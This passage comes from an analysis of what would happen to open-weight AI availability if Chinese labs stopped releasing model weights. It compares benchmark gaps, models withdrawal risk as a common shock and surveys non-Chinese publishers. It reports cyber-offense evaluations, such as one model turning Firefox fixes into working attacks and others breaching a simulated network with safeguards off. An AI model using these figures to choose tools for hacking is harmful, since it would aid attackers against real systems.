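Closed models have also improved. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on the Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro at 47, up one point from five days earlier. Moonshot is now 18 points behind, so it no longer passes the strict test of being within ten points, and no Chinese lab does. Without K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model would trail the best closed model by about 30 points. A Moonshot withdrawal in December would therefore turn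 a moderate lag into a large one, but nobody would lose a frontier-class substitute, because none of the Chinese open-weight models is one now.

### Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, probably for commercial reasons, is a real example of a strong lab holding back. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro twelve days before Qwen4-Max became generally available on 16 November, so it is unclear whether Alibaba's weights would have added anything.

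On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Alibaba reported scores of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max and 67.2 for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot reported 65.7 for K3.1 Pro, 42.3 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 41.8 for GLM-5.3, in figures reprinted by IT之家. The two companies' results are roughly comparable, since their scores for K3.1 Pro differ by only 1.5 points and Artificial Analysis measured 67. On DeepSWE, Qwen4-Max was level with K3.1 Pro and slightly behind V4.1 Flash.

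Keeping Qwen4-Max closed therefore did not lower the best open-model score on either Terminal-Bench or DeepSWE. But if Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed as well, the best of these open models would have scored about 42 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 48.5 if Qwen4-Max had been open. Assuming an even chance that Moonshot releases its model, opening Qwen4-Max would raise the expected best open score by about three points on Terminal-Bench and not at all on DeepSWE.

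Alibaba's case provides little evidence about what happens when a leader stops, because Alibaba wasn't the leader and made its choice after a better model was already out. The closest thing to a test would be Moonshot withholding its next flagship while it still has an 11-point lead.

### Why a common shock outweighs the number of labs

So far the labs have stopped one at a time. Suppose that n labs can publish weights of a given quality and that each does so with probability p, independently of the rest. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A common shock, such as a state order, stops all of them with probability c. The chance that somebody publishes is then:

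P = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The table uses illustrative values, p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, which are not estimates of what the labs or Beijing will do.

| Labs able to publish | Chance that at least one does, with no common shock | With a 30% chance of a common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.699 |

In the last column, where the chance of a common shock (c) is 0.3, P never exceeds 0.70, however many labs there are. The sixth lab adds about one percentage point and the seventh half a point. Lowering c raises P far more. With only two labs and c = 0.1, P is 0.675, about the same as with five labs and c = 0.3. For judging whether Chinese labs will keep releasing weights, it is therefore more useful to study the common shock than to look for a tenth lab.

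The right n also depends on which capability level matters. In April, three labs were within two points of the top, so the chance of weights at that level was 0.61 on these inputs. In November, only Moonshot was near 46, so n is 1 and the chance of weights at that level is 0.35. Four labs reached at least 32 (0.66), and six reached at least 30 (0.69). The supply of top-level weights became much more fragile between April and November because one lab pulled ahead, even though none had dropped out.

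If an order covered only Moonshot and DeepSeek, the two labs that the draft export thresholds most plausibly cover, the other four of the six labs in the middle count could still publish. The chance that at least one lab does would be 0.7 × 0.984 + 0.3 × 0.9375, or about 0.97. But the chance of weights at Moonshot's level would still be 0.35, because the order would stop the only lab with a model that good.

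If all the labs stop together, the loss also grows with time, at the pace at which open weights would otherwise have improved, whereas rivals' next releases end the loss when only one lab stops. Artificial Analysis wrote in April that the best open-weight model scored 54, up from 22 a year earlier. That is a gain of about 2.7 points a month on that version of the index. At that pace, a six-month halt would mean a loss of around 16 points, not counting releases from labs in other countries.

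Some shocks slow the labs without stopping them. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had fewer advanced chips. American labs have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware estimates that the tighter rules and the obstacles to distillation could together widen the Chinese labs' lag, now three to six months, to as much as nine.

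In the formula, a slowdown like that doesn't change p, but it reduces the number of labs able to reach a given level by a given date. In the gap calculation, it lengthens the replacement time. If every lab took twice as long to release its next model, a gap like GLM-5.2's in June would have totaled 80 point-weeks instead of 40. The lab that withdraws and the labs expected to replace it need the same chips, so a shortage is likely to cause a withdrawal just when replacement is slowest.

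### Where the gap misleads

Index points do not measure risk, because harm usually depends on whether a model can do one particular thing well enough. If a kind of misuse needed a model that scores 30, Moonshot's withdrawal would not affect it, because at least five other Chinese labs would still supply one. If it needed a score of 40, the withdrawal would prevent it until someone caught up, even though the 11-point gap is the same in both cases.

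Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, warns that an average can hide a model's very different result on one test. K3.1 Pro's lead varies widely by skill. All the figures below come from Moonshot.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | GLM-5.3 | Loss without K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 65.7 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work) | 38.1 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 22.4 |
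| BioMysteryBench (biology) | 80.6 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 0.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 77.0 | 66.9 | None |
| xdev-bench-hard (finding and exploiting software flaws) | 81.0 | 85.7 | 57.1 | None |

The three models score almost the same on the one biology test, so the general gap is almost no use to someone worried about biological misuse. In scientific computing, Moonshot's model scores more than twice as high as the next model. The table leaves out Tencent's Hy4, and including it might make some of the larger losses smaller.

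Even within hacking, which lab leads depends on the test. DeepSeek is ahead on Moonshot's internal test. On Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, Franzen reports, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 64%, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 57%, and Moonshot's earlier K3 only 41%. If Moonshot withdrew, the top open-weight score would therefore fall seven points on the Cyber Index and stay the same on Moonshot's test. The Cyber Index result is a little surprising, because Moonshot limited its model's hacking skills before release. The two tests presumably measure different abilities.

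A lab well behind the leader can still release a model capable of causing harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a report from 29 October which found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. GLM-5.3 ranked fourth in November, 14 points behind the leader. Persuading Moonshot to stop would not have protected against this danger, because a different lab makes GLM-5.3.

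If one lab stopped, the others might release more or less than before. A rival might publish sooner if the leader stopped, because it could then claim the best open-weight model in the world and get the attention that brings. Today that rival would be Tencent. But one lab's release also seems to prompt others. Within days of seeing K3's weights, Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8, though it had kept nearly all its earlier Max models closed. If Moonshot had not published K3, Alibaba might well have kept Qwen3.8-Max closed too, and the loss in August would then have been larger than the gap between Moonshot and the next lab.

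Z.ai's recent behaviour points towards the more pessimistic version. It released GLM-5.3-Flash's weights on the first day and GLM-5.3's after two weeks, and it has given no date for GLM-5.4's. Xataka reports that Z.ai also dropped the MIT licence for GLM-5.3 and required a security review from hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue. Xataka suspects that Z.ai, now well known, mainly wants people to pay and is giving safety as the official reason. Both motives may be real. Alibaba and Z.ai each withheld a new flagship's weights in the same fortnight, without any public order to do so. As far as anyone knows, Alibaba's decision is permanent, while Z.ai has not said how long it will wait.

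If one lab's stopping makes others more likely to stop, the formula overstates the chance that at least one keeps publishing, even when no order comes. Suppose that Moonshot stopped and the other five labs in the original middle count became less willing to publish, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.3. The chance that at least one of them publishes would fall from 0.97 to 0.83 without a common shock, and from 0.68 to 0.58 with one. Both drops are smaller than the one caused by the shock, which lowers the chance from 0.97 to 0.68 when p is 0.5.

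## What would remain if every Chinese lab stopped

If every Chinese lab stopped publishing weights, the models they have already released would remain available. Anyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, while the best open-weight model from outside China scores 31. To get a better open-weight model, people would have to improve the existing weights themselves or wait for a lab elsewhere to publish one, while closed models kept advancing.

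### Improving the weights already published

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, which shows how much people could still improve published weights. About three months of this work raised the score from 44 to 55 on version 4.3 of the index. The best closed model scored 58 at the time, so the work removed 11 points of K3's 14-point deficit. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro also ran commands more reliably in real use, with reliability 7.9% above average on Agent Arena, compared with 4.5% below average for K3.

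By Sebastian Raschka's figures, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's, so the closed models it matched were 131 days newer than those K3 matched (100 + 95 − 64). One round of further training therefore matched about four months of progress at the closed frontier.

An outside lab would probably gain less than Moonshot did, because Moonshot had K3's original training data, the engineers who built K3 and, if Anthropic is right, millions of Claude's answers. K3.1 Pro has also already had the most useful extra training, which leaves less to gain for anyone who starts from it. Four more months is therefore an optimistic estimate for a second round, though a team that wants only one narrow skill could still do well.

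### What it costs to run and train a model this large

Tom's Hardware gives the memory of Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip as 288 gigabytes and that of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT as 144, which leads to these minimum numbers of chips for K3.1 Pro:

| Task | Memory needed | Rubin R200 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the weights at 4-bit | 1.4 TB | 5 | 10 |
| Hold the weights at 16-bit | 5.6 TB | 20 | 39 |
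| Train all the weights | About 45 TB | 156 | 312 |

The last row uses a rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the values that training tracks for each one. Real systems need more chips because they also need memory for the text they are processing. Training a small set of added weights while leaving the originals unchanged takes little more hardware than running the model. That works well for a narrow task, but it may not be enough to repeat K3.1 Pro's broad improvement.

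Most users would instead pay a company to host the model. In November, Artificial Analysis listed 19 companies hosting K3.1 Pro, 27 hosting DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 29 hosting GLM-5.3. Only Tencent hosted Hy4, so Hy4's users would need a new host if Tencent also ended that service. Large companies that want to start hosting K3.1 Pro need an agreement with Moonshot, which might be hard to get after a government order.

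Chinese models are also cheap to use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that, at the developers' own prices, a long simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Other hosts might charge more or less, but competition between them should keep prices close to the cost of computing.

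### The publishers outside China

Five of the twelve labs in Artificial Analysis' November comparison are not Chinese. Thinking Machines, an American company run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, leads those five.

| Publisher | Model | Total / active parameters | Score, version 5.0.1 | Points below K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Small | 594B / 17B | 31 | 15 |
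| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | 1.1T / 52B | 26 | 20 |
| Institute of Foundation Models (UAE) | K2 Horizon | 375B / 23B | 18 | 28 |
| Reflection (US) | Beam 1.0 | 501B / 23B | 18 | 28 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120B / 12B | 14 | 32 |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | – | – | – |
| Google (US) | Gemma 4 31B | 31B / 31B | – | – |
| Meta (US) | – | – | – | – |

A dash marks an unconfirmed value. An organisation that refuses to use Chinese models already faces the 15-point drop. For everyone else, the drop is how much labs outside China must improve before they add anything to availability. It is only one point more than the loss from removing Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek, because Inkling 2 Small scores just below GLM-5.3 and just above the models from Xiaomi and Ant. This fallback depends heavily on Thinking Machines, without which the drop would be 20 points.

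The comparison includes no model from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Epoch AI gave gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, 140.8 points on its capability index. An open Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 145.8, though the margins of error overlap, and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026 and had not released a successor by late November, according to Tom's Hardware. Meta offered Muse Spark, also from April, only through an API. All three companies have closed models well ahead of K3.1 Pro, so they could fill the gap at once by releasing the weights.

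Thinking Machines is improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* gives the lab's smaller July model a 10, probably on the current version of the index, and that model's successor scored 31 about four months later. The lab's first model, Inkling, scored 41 on version 4.1 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). GLM-5.2 had 51 on that version, and three other Chinese labs were also ahead of Inkling.

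These scores give a rough estimate of when a lab outside China might match K3.1 Pro. GLM-5.3 scored one point above Kimi K3 in September and one point above Inkling 2 Small in November, so Inkling 2 Small is probably about as capable as K3. Moonshot had published K3's weights less than four months earlier. The same lag after K3.1 Pro would end in early March 2027. A match will probably take longer, because K3.1 Pro was a larger jump and no other Chinese lab had matched it by early December either.

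### How far these publishers rely on Chinese models

A halt might also slow the labs that are supposed to replace the Chinese ones. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It may well have done the same for Inkling 2.

Other publishers have drawn on Chinese work in earlier models. Mistral's Large 3, from December 2025, closely follows the architecture of DeepSeek's V3. Nvidia has trained Nemotron models on answers generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models. The Institute of Foundation Models built K2 Think, a reasoning model from 2025, on a Qwen base, though the institute has also trained models from scratch. These labs' current models may depend on Chinese work less, or in different ways.

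All of them could keep using the Chinese models and papers that are already public, but they would have no new Chinese models to learn from. That loss would matter more as their own models improved, because a lab learns little from a model weaker than its own. Inkling 2 Small is 15 points below K3.1 Pro, so Thinking Machines could still learn from K3.1 Pro for some time.

Governments that build national models are in a similar position. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were made, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. More than half therefore use somebody else's weights, though not always Chinese ones. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western startups and researchers as relying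 on each new Chinese model as a stronger base, a teacher and a source of synthetic data. Sequoia invests in AI startups, some of which would be harmed by a halt.

### How quickly a frozen stock would fall behind

If nobody published better weights, open models would fall another month behind closed models every month. How far behind they would start depends on what the estimate measures.

Epoch AI's average of four months comes from its general capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favors open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of repeated random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. For example, Google's Gemini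 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, was already out five months before Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simpler calculation, measuring the lag from when a closed model first reached the same Intelligence Index score. It put GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used its own combined measure and found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 Pro was not the best open-weight model by most measures, which may explain part of the difference.

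AISI measured only hacking ability, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's unpublished tests had found lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

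Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, used Epoch's hacking index to put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Epoch had also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, according to its list of work on open models.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag when measured | Lag after a year with no better weights |
|---|---|---|---|
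| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months (6 on the strict test) | 16 to 18 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 16 to 19 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 18 to 19 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning | 7 months | 19 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | CAISI's combined measure | 8 months | 20 months |

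The last column adds twelve months. After a year, the choice of estimate matters much less than the halt. One more round of further training as productive as Moonshot's would reduce each figure by about four months.

On Epoch's index, closed models gained about a point a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (158.2). Open models trailed by 8 points on average in early 2026. If closed models kept improving at the same pace and no new open models were released, the gap would grow to about 20 points after a year, roughly the difference between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

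Most of these estimates may start from too small a lag. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which labs cannot prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, partly because some companies that host open models may run them badly. PYMNTS reports that Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that labs cannot train on most of it. K3.1 Pro's gap to the best closed model then grew from 3 points to 18, though partly because Anthropic had released a stronger model.

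A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in the same month that AISI reported a lag of four to seven months. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, and open models had not yet made a similar one.

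AI models' hacking ability jumped again in the autumn. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run with their safeguards off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight releases had stopped in June, the best open model for hacking would have been GLM-5.2, which stalled around the eleventh of 32 steps on a much easier network. The delay in open models catching up would give defenders more time to repair their systems.

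### Whether other labs would fill the space

Constellation Research's *Get ready for US open LLMs and just in time* predicted a surge of American open-model providers in the second half of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power, so they benefit from cheap models that run on their servers. By November the prediction had partly come true. Thinking Machines had released a second generation, Mistral had published Large 4 in the same week as K3.1 Pro, and the small Inkling 2 Mini had tied with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 20 points. Microsoft (2026) also argued in a letter that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model.

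If Chinese labs stopped, these companies would have another reason to publish, because they could win customers more easily without a cheaper and better rival appearing every few weeks. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* notes that Inkling cost slightly more to use at release than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4, which were as good or better at text and code.

The opposite view is based on what the strongest American labs have done so far. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes their open releases as voluntary one-offs that developers cannot plan around. The leading labs keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. The institute proposes that Congress let the labs cooperate on security without risking antitrust cases if they release the weights of capable models on a regular schedule, after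 independent risk tests. This incentive would be unnecessary if the labs were about to fill the gap anyway. The institute concedes that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release and harmless to the labs' own business.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" with closed ones. Chinese labs have been catching up fastest, and the companies most able to replace them make their money from closed models. The weights Chinese labs have already released would also compete with new releases. A new American model that scored 40 would appeal to organisations that avoid Chinese models, but everyone else could already download a Chinese model that scores 46.

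The evidence supports the optimists about models at the level of Inkling 2 Small and the sceptics about the frontier. Other labs would almost certainly keep releasing open-weight models that score in the 30s, and one of the smaller Western labs would probably pass K3.1 Pro during 2027. Nothing OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has done suggests they would release the weights of their best models because China had stopped. If the United States also restricted open weights, Thinking Machines, Reflection and Nvidia could not fill the gap. The strongest remaining publisher would be Mistral, whose best open model scores 20 points below K3.1 Pro.
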